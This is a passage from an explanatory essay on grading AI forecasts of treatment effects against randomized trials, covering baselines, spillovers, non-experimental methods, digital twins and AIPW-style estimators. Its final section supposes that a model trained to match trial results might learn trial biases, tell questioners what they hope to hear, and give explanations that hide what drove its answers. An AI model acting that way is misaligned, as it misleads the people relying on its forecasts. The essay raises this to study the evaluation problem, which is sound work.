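4. Compare the forecasts' mean squared error with the error from copying the average of the other sites each time.

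Here is an invented example with four sites, ignoring chance error.

| Site | Actual effect | Average of the other three | AI system's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6.0 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 5.3 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4.7 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 4.0 | 6 |

Copying has a mean squared error of 8.9 and the AI system has 1.5, so the AI system's skill relative to copying is 1 − 1.5/8.9 = 0.83. Correlation would be a poor score here because almost any forecaster looks better than copying. The higher the omitted result, the lower the average of the rest, so copying has a correlation of −1 with the actual effects.

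The same quirk makes copying a weak baseline when there are few sites. A forecaster who predicted the overall average of 5 for every site would have an error of 5.0 and a skill of 0.44, without knowing anything about how the sites differ. With 111 sites, this advantage shrinks to less than 2% of the error. In a smaller trial, the evaluator can add a second baseline by asking the AI system for a forecast without describing the missing site, much as Koyun removed the description of the treatment.

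The effects also have to differ between sites by more than chance. Opower's 111 estimates had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points and an average standard error of 0.18, so chance accounts for roughly (0.18/0.45)² = 16% of their variance. A perfect forecaster could therefore have had a skill of about 0.84, which makes the failure of Allcott's site-by-site predictions more informative. Few programmes have trials at so many sites, and the number of sites limits the precision of the test, however many people each site enrols.

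The choice of which sites to leave out also matters. Allcott predicted each of the first ten sites from the other nine and found that a more flexible model cut the typical error by about 5%. That test could not show that all ten sites were unusually responsive. Leaving out the latest sites is a harder test and closer to the decision a new utility faces, but it can't show how accurate the predictions would be for utilities that never join.

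A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that runs this test with a language model. It did find papers such as *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, which use a model's predictions to make a trial's estimate for its own participants more precise. Li and Ji's climate simulation comes closer because it measured the error in the effect for each country. An evaluator could use the same kind of data to compare language models with the average of the other countries.

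*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* measures how well copying does. Vivalt used the 2020 data on 47 combinations of programme and outcome, such as the effect of cash transfers on school enrolment. A weighted average of the other studies differed from the left-out study's result by a median of 0.093 SD and a mean of 0.170 SD, with the mean raised by some very large errors. The studies' results have been public for years, so testing a language model against copying would require a new multi-site trial, with the forecasts recorded before any site reports results.

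*Snake Oil or Panacea?* (2026) examines methods that use language models to predict people's behaviour from descriptions of experimental tasks. These methods often picked up accidental patterns that failed under new experimental conditions, and they sometimes predicted the reverse of the true relationship. Standard validation did not reveal these failures. A system that predicts well for new patients at familiar clinics could fail in the same way at a new clinic.

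### Spillovers and scale

A trial can also produce a wrong estimate for its own population. Suppose 1,000 people in a town are looking for work, there are 550 vacancies, and a programme coaches half of the job seekers, chosen at random. Of the coached group, 300 find work (60%), and of the others, 250 do (50%). The measured gain is 10 percentage points. But 550 people would have found work without the programme, so the coaching only changed who got the jobs. A forecaster who said the programme would not raise employment in the town would be right, but scoring that forecast against the trial result would show an error of 10 percentage points.

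This is a spillover, in which one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Spillovers can also make a trial understate a benefit. For example, 20% of a town might catch an infection if nobody were vaccinated. If a random half of the town were vaccinated, 4% of the vaccinated and 12% of the unvaccinated might catch it. The unvaccinated would benefit too, because there would be fewer people to catch it from. The trial would show a difference of 8 points between the two groups, but infections in the whole town would have fallen from 20% to 8%, a drop of 12 points.

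Researchers can measure these effects by randomizing whole towns instead of people. In the job example, employment would be 55% in towns with the programme and 55% in towns without it. Researchers can also coach a quarter of job seekers in some towns and three quarters in others, and evaluators can ask for a forecast at each level. Because towns are the units of analysis, the standard error depends mainly on the number of towns. The design works only if people in one town do not compete for jobs in another.

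Other effects appear only when a programme becomes very large. Deaton and Cartwright give the example of a better way to fertilize cocoa. Suppose the method raises a farmer's harvest from 100 sacks to 120 in a small trial, and a sack sells for $30. The farmer's income rises from $3,000 to $3,600. If every cocoa farmer adopts the method and the extra supply pushes the price down to $22, each farmer's income falls to $2,640. The $600 gain measured in the trial is correct for a farmer who switches alone, but each farmer loses $360 when all of them switch.

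The union's campaign in Kenya was also a reaction to scale. Few people would have objected to 64 contract teachers, but 18,000 threatened the pay and job security of permanent staff. Bold and colleagues could observe some of the consequences only because the national programme began during their trial. Evaluators grading a forecast about a national policy will rarely have such evidence, so they should at least ask separately for the effect in a small trial and the effect at full scale. A system that gives the same figure for both may be right, but it should be able to explain why prices, queues and political opposition would stay the same.

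## Relying on the grade where no trial will be run

Nobody will randomly assign people to lose their jobs or to breathe traffic fumes for 30 years, but people often ask AI systems about the effects of such things. A system's success in forecasting hundreds of trials is a reason to trust its answers to these ungraded questions only if the questions resemble the graded ones in whatever makes the system's errors large or small.

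The calculation for patients in a new population also works for a difference in the mix of questions. Suppose a system's mean squared error is 0.001 on questions about effects within a year and 0.020 on questions about later effects.

| | Effects within a year | Later effects | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that trials answer | 90% | 10% | 0.0029 | 0.05 SD |
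| Questions that people ask | 20% | 80% | 0.0162 | 0.13 SD |

The system's accuracy on each kind of question is the same in both rows, but its typical error more than doubles because the mix of questions changes. An evaluator who knows the error for each kind can reweight the errors to match the new mix. If no trial has ever measured the later effects, the evaluator doesn't know the error for those questions and can't make this correction.

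Researchers usually run trials on questions whose answers are uncertain. Many everyday causal questions are easier, so a grade from trials may understate how often the system is right about them. But trials also rarely test beliefs that everyone holds confidently and wrongly, and a system trained on what people have written will probably share those beliefs.

Ethics committees do not let researchers assign people at random to treatments expected to be harmful. Nearly all the graded treatments were therefore designed to help, so a system that always predicts a small benefit will do well. It would do badly on questions about the effects of lead pipes or losing a job. Trials also tend to be small and short, so they seldom show what happens when a whole country adopts a policy or when a patient takes a drug for 20 years.

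The system may also have less information than it had when it was graded. In Vivalt's test, the models read detailed registered plans, whereas a member of the public might type two sentences. An evaluator can at least measure the effect of this difference by asking about the same trials again using two-sentence descriptions.

### Testing other methods against trials

Economists faced this problem long before language models existed. They had statistical methods for estimating a programme's effect without randomizing. They needed these methods most where nobody had run a trial, but could only check them by comparing their estimates with the results of existing trials.

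*Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) uses data from the National Supported Work programme. In the mid-1970s, the programme gave temporary jobs to randomly chosen qualified applicants with very poor prospects, including former drug addicts and ex-offenders. LaLonde kept the 297 men in the treatment group but replaced the 425 in the control group with men from two national surveys. The table gives the estimated effect on 1978 earnings, in 1982 dollars.

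| Method | Trial's control group | Income survey | Population survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare earnings in 1978 | $886 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Adjust for age, schooling and race | $798 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| Compare growth in earnings since 1975 | $847 | $425 | $1,714 |
| Adjust for everything recorded | $662 | −$1,228 | −$805 |

The survey men had earned about $19,000 or $14,000 in 1975, depending on the survey, and the trainees about $3,000. Adjusting for every recorded variable removed most of the resulting error, but the estimates still had the wrong sign. Comparing growth in earnings gave estimates closer to the trial result. But LaLonde argued that a careful economist would have rejected that method, because the trainees were younger and had just had a period of unusually low earnings, so their earnings would have risen even without the training.

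The usual checks did not reliably catch the bad estimates either. For the women in the programme, one comparison group passed the same checks as the real control group but produced an estimate of the effect that was about $2,100 too large.

Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reanalyzed the data in 1999. They used only the men whose 1974 earnings were also known, and they discarded survey men who were very different from the trainees. Their estimates came close to the trial's figure of $1,794 for this group. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, repeated the analysis with a range of modern methods and found that this success was somewhat unusual. With the population survey, many methods again came close to $1,794. With the income survey, after they removed the men who were hard to compare, every method gave a negative effect, whereas the trial gave $306.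 The estimates were too imprecise for this difference to be significant. On LaLonde's original sample of men, the modern methods also failed to match the trial.

Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, which estimates an effect that must be zero. The programme could not have changed what the men earned in 1975, before it began, yet every non-experimental method gave a large negative estimate for its effect on those earnings. The comparison groups therefore differed from the trainees in ways the test's adjustments had missed, even in the sample where the final estimate looked right. That sample also gave poor estimates of how the effect varied between men. The estimated effects for different types of men ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the trial data, but from −$5,667 to $7,102 in the survey comparison.

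A match with one trial, or with one much-studied dataset, is weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere. Placebo tests need no trial, so researchers can run them on the question they can't otherwise check. Lin and colleagues' test of whether simulated participants change race between conditions is one example. Placebo tests are harder to devise for direct forecasts, because a language model can correctly answer that a programme cannot alter last year's earnings and still be bad at predicting next year's.

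In the RCT-DUPLICATE project, published in 2023, Shirley Wang and colleagues used American insurance claims to imitate 32 drug trials, copying the patients, treatments and outcomes as closely as the records allowed. Their estimates correlated with the trials' results at 0.82. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials they could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. They had not planned this split in advance, so the gap may be somewhat exaggerated. The gap still suggests that a good part of the disagreement came from asking a slightly different question, not from the lack of randomization.

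### Thirty-seven job-training trials

Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, returned to job training with tax records covering all American adults. Each "digital twin" is a prediction of what a trainee would have earned without the programme, based on earlier earnings, industry, age, family and neighbourhood. The researchers made these predictions with decision trees trained on people who never enrolled, not with a language model or simulated people. They then estimated the programme's effect by subtracting the predicted earnings from the trainees' actual earnings in the tax records. This is easier than forecasting a trial, because only one of the two potential outcomes has to be predicted.

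They checked the method against 37 randomized trials of 24 programmes, run between 2000 and 2019 with 21,092 participants in the treatment groups. The outcome was average annual earnings two to five years after enrolment, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.93. The typical gap between them was $2,333, some of which was chance error. Both estimates use the same trainees, so only the noise in the two comparison figures has to come out:

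typical bias = √(2,333² − 1,366² − 795²) ≈ $1,717

Here $1,366 is the typical chance error in the trials' control groups and $795 is the chance error in the predictions. Adding back the chance error in the final estimates brings the method's total error to $2,073, slightly less than the trials' $2,126. That total assumes the method uses the larger groups of trainees available outside trials. With the trials' own treatment groups, its error is $2,257, slightly more than the trials' error.

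The improvement since 1986 is large. LaLonde's regression has a typical bias of $4,485 when applied to the same 37 trials. Neither better data nor a flexible model was enough alone. A linear regression using all the new records was still off by $2,698, and a flexible model with only a small sample and LaLonde's variables was off by $3,397.

Chetty and colleagues assume that the bias in a new estimate comes from the same distribution as the biases in the 37 trials. They do not claim that the method is unbiased, and their own test rejects that idea. Relying on an AI forecaster requires the same assumption. For it to be reasonable, people should enrol in the new programme for much the same reasons as in the tested ones. The researchers therefore confine the method to career training for working-age adults with a work history, and exclude highly selective programmes.

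So far the method has been extended to other years and sites of one programme, Year Up United, which combines classes with an internship. A trial in 2013 and 2014 put the programme's effect at $9,627 a year, and the method gives $10,116 for the same people. Its estimates of the effect two years after enrolment rise from $5,198 for people who joined in 2007 to $12,000 for those who joined in 2017, then fall to $9,077 for those who joined in 2022. In one city the estimated effect more than tripled between 2007 and 2022, while in another it stayed at about $6,800.

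If these estimates are right, relying on the old trial can be riskier than relying on the method's untested estimate. At a site where the true effect is $7,000 (one standard deviation) above the trial's average, the trial's figure would typically be off by $7,050 and the method's by $2,073.

This is about as favourable a case for the premise as one could hope to find, because nine of the 37 trials tested Year Up United itself. A programme of another type may be less safe. Without the trials of welfare-to-work schemes and subsidized jobs, the estimated bias falls to zero, so $1,717 is probably too pessimistic for ordinary training and too optimistic for those schemes. Similar methods have shown substantial bias for Facebook advertising and for programmes in developing countries, where the data said less about why people were treated. (Raj Chetty also leads an organization that uses these methods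 to invest in training programmes.)

Evaluators can use the same approach for language models by attaching the error measured on trials to each new forecast in the same field. For job training, the margin is 1.96 × $2,073, or about $4,060. This is smaller than the $5,699 standard deviation of the true effects, so the estimates can separate good programmes from ordinary ones. In Vivalt's study, GPT-6 Astra's noise-adjusted squared error was 0.0145, which is a typical miss of 0.12 SD and a margin of 0.24 SD. A forecast equal to the mean of the other papers typically misses by only about 0.18 SD. The model's margin is therefore wider than the usual difference between one effect and another, even for a new question exactly like the graded ones. Much of the model's error comes from a few very large misses, so the margin would be too wide for most forecasts and far too narrow for some.

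### From tested simulations to untested ones

Some researchers go further with simulated participants. After showing that a model reproduces human results in one experiment, they use it in place of people in another. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this "validate-then-simulate" and describe what its supporters propose. Some argue that a model which plays trust games as people do can be used to study human trust in general. Others would use simulation where no trial will ever check the answer: for groups that are hard to recruit, people from the past, or experiments like the Stanford prison study that would now be thought unethical.

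The evidence offered for such substitution is often weaker than it sounds. In one large replication, language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects from 156 published experiments. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, so a match on significance is weak evidence that a prediction is right. The share of main effects they reproduced fell from 77% to 42% in studies of socially sensitive topics such as race. Only one of 53 studies in a recent review had compared models' predictions with human ones on new scenarios. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), another version of Peng and colleagues' work, similarly criticizes the early evidence for twins of survey respondents for coming from a narrow set of known experiments and surveys.

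Hullman and colleagues set out two conditions for treating simulated answers as human ones. The scenarios, including those the researchers hope to generalize to, must not be in the training data. The model's errors must also be unrelated to whatever the study is comparing. If they are related, answers close to the human ones can still give the wrong effect, as in the earlier example of two survey simulations. Researchers can rule this out only by collecting the human data that the simulation was supposed to replace.

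Choosing at random which interventions to test makes the premise true by design. Suppose a school district has 400 possible text messages to parents that vary in wording, sender and time of day. It tests 40 of them, chosen at random, and compares the results with a model's forecasts. Because the choice was random, the average error on those 40 is an unbiased estimate of the average error on all 400, and the district can calculate its standard error. This works even if the model has memorized some of the messages. Benjamin Manning and John Horton have used the same idea for economic games, varying the rules to create a large set and testing a random sample. But every message on the list has to be one the district could have tested, so this method cannot show whether to trust a forecast about the prison experiment.

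Hullman and colleagues accept simulations for exploratory work, such as finding a confusing instruction or choosing which design to try on people. They object to using simulations to confirm a hypothesis, where researchers expect a guarantee. Chetty and colleagues require only that the bias be small compared with the differences a decision depends on. That standard is more useful to a minister who must choose a policy this year and cannot run a trial. But trials of similar policies are still needed to show how large the bias usually is, and there are none for many of the uses that supporters propose.

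### Putting the predictions inside a trial

If a trial is possible but expensive, researchers can use a model's predictions to make it smaller without having to trust them. As in the transformed outcome, Y is a participant's outcome, T is 1 with the treatment and 0 without it, and p is the probability of getting it. A model that has not seen the trial's data predicts the person's outcome with the treatment, h₁, and without it, h₀. The estimated effect is

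estimate = average of [ h₁ − h₀ + T(Y − h₁)/p − (1 − T)(Y − h₀)/(1 − p) ]

The first part, h₁ − h₀, is the model's estimate of the effect. The rest measures the model's error on the observed outcomes and corrects for it. Statisticians call this method augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW).

The four patients from the first section show how it works. Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev would have 12, 9, 14 and 5 symptom-free days with the drug and 8, 9, 6 and 9 without it, an average effect of 2. Two of them get the drug, so p is one half. Three models supply predictions:

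- The accurate model predicts every outcome correctly.
- The optimistic model is right about outcomes without the drug but adds 10 days to every outcome with it, so it thinks the average effect is 12.
- The confused model thinks the drug does nothing, and expects 7 days for Ana and Carla and 10 for Ben and Dev either way.

| Predictions used | Estimates from the six possible draws | Average | Standard error |
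|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 4, 1, 3, 0, 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Accurate model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Optimistic model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Confused model | 3, 7, 1, 3, −3, 1 | 2 | 3.0 |

The confused model's own estimate of the effect is zero. When Ana and Carla are drawn to get the drug, the corrections are 2 × (12 − 7) = 10 for Ana, 2 × (14 − 7) = 14 for Carla, and −2 × (9 − 10) = 2 each for Ben and Dev. They add up to 28, so the estimate is 0 + 28/4 = 7. That is a bad estimate, but the average over all six draws is still 2. The optimistic model does no harm here, because its mistake is the same for everyone and exactly half the patients get the drug. A model's value depends on whether it predicts which patients will do well, and an error in its estimate of the drug's effect does not bias the result.

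The confused model doubled the standard error, so researchers need protection against bad predictions. *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called H-AIPW. It calculates the estimate once with each of several AI models and once with an ordinary statistical model fitted to the trial's own data, then takes a weighted average, with weights chosen to minimize the variance. A useless model gets little weight, and in a large trial the average is at least as precise as the best of the separate estimates. In tests on samples of 75 people from real experiments, the method matched the precision of the standard estimate with up to 20% fewer participants.

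*Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* describes a related method, CALM, designed for trials that collect text such as clinical notes or answers to open questions. It first removes from the language model's prediction whatever age, education and other recorded characteristics already explain. What remains gets a weight:

weight = covariance of prediction and outcome / variance of prediction

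Both quantities are calculated among similar people, so the model's predictions can get a lot of weight among patients it predicts well and none among the rest. In simulations based on a trial of mobile apps for depression, CALM's estimates varied less than those of the other methods tested. In the real trial, CALM gave narrower confidence intervals and found an effect among Hispanic women that the other methods missed. Like any surprising result in a small subgroup, that finding needs to be confirmed in a new trial.

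The gain in precision depends on how the researchers put the question to the model. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Jaylin Lowe and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini which of about 1,000 defendants would be arrested again. It predicted that none would, which didn't help tell them apart. So they showed it pairs of defendants, asked which was more likely to reoffend, and counted how often it picked each one. They used the same approach, with abstracts as the text, in an experiment on whether free access to scientific papers increases how often they are cited. In the best case, precision improved as much as it would have from adding nearly 50% more papers.

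None of this helps with questions that cannot be tested in a randomized trial. It does make trials cheaper, which should allow some predictions to be graded that otherwise would not be.

### What a model would learn from being rewarded for matching trials

Developers might also hope to improve the ungraded answers by training a model on the graded ones. If they reward low squared error, the forecast that earns the most is the average result that trials of that description report:

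best-rewarded forecast = true average effect + average bias in such trials

Chance error in trial results slows a model's learning but averages out, whereas consistent bias does not. Suppose a knee treatment lowers pain by 3 points, and open trials, in which patients know which treatment they are getting, overstate relief by 4 points. The forecast that scores best for an open trial is then 7, and a model that gave the true effect of 3 would lose marks. A model that also learned to recognize open trials could forecast 7 for them and 3 for blinded ones, and both forecasts would be useful to the people running the trials. It is unclear which number it would give a patient who asked whether the treatment works. Unreported failed trials cause the same problem, because the model then learns the average of the published results.

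Training on trials rewards anything that helps to predict a reported result. A model might learn that effects shrink when a trial is large, or that a certain kind of sponsor tends to report success. Neither fact helps a doctor whose patient is not in a trial. The reward also doesn't depend on how the model answers questions outside trials. Two models that forecast every trial equally well would earn the same reward, even if one gives its honest best guess about a new school policy and the other tells the questioner what they hope to hear.

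The reward does not cover reasons either, so a model can still do well just by recognizing a drug's class, as in the example of antibodies for psoriasis. Training would weed out reasoning that leads to inaccurate predictions, but not wrong reasoning that doesn't hurt predictions on the training questions, such as a false theory of how a class of drugs works that happens to fit every drug tested so far. The model's written explanation may not show what it relied on. Hullman and colleagues cite several studies in which models' explanations left out features of the question that had systematically changed their answers.

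Developers could narrow the gap by rewarding models for accurately forecasting more of a trial's measurements. If a drug works by blocking an enzyme, for example, the enzyme's activity should fall, a higher dose should lower it further, and patients without the enzyme should not benefit. A model that relies on the average for drugs of that type may well get these details wrong. Developers can test a model's explanation this way only where a trial has measured the details, but an explanation that has passed several such tests is a better guide to an untested drug than a correct forecast alone.

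Forecasts may also change which questions are graded in future. If trials were concentrated where the models are uncertain, as Vivalt suggests, the models' confident mistakes would go undiscovered. To find some of these, a funder could reserve some trials for randomly chosen questions on which the models are confident. If the models are badly wrong on 10% of such questions, five trials have a 41% chance of including at least one of these mistakes, and 20 have an 88% chance. The choice is limited to questions that someone is able and willing to test in a randomized trial.
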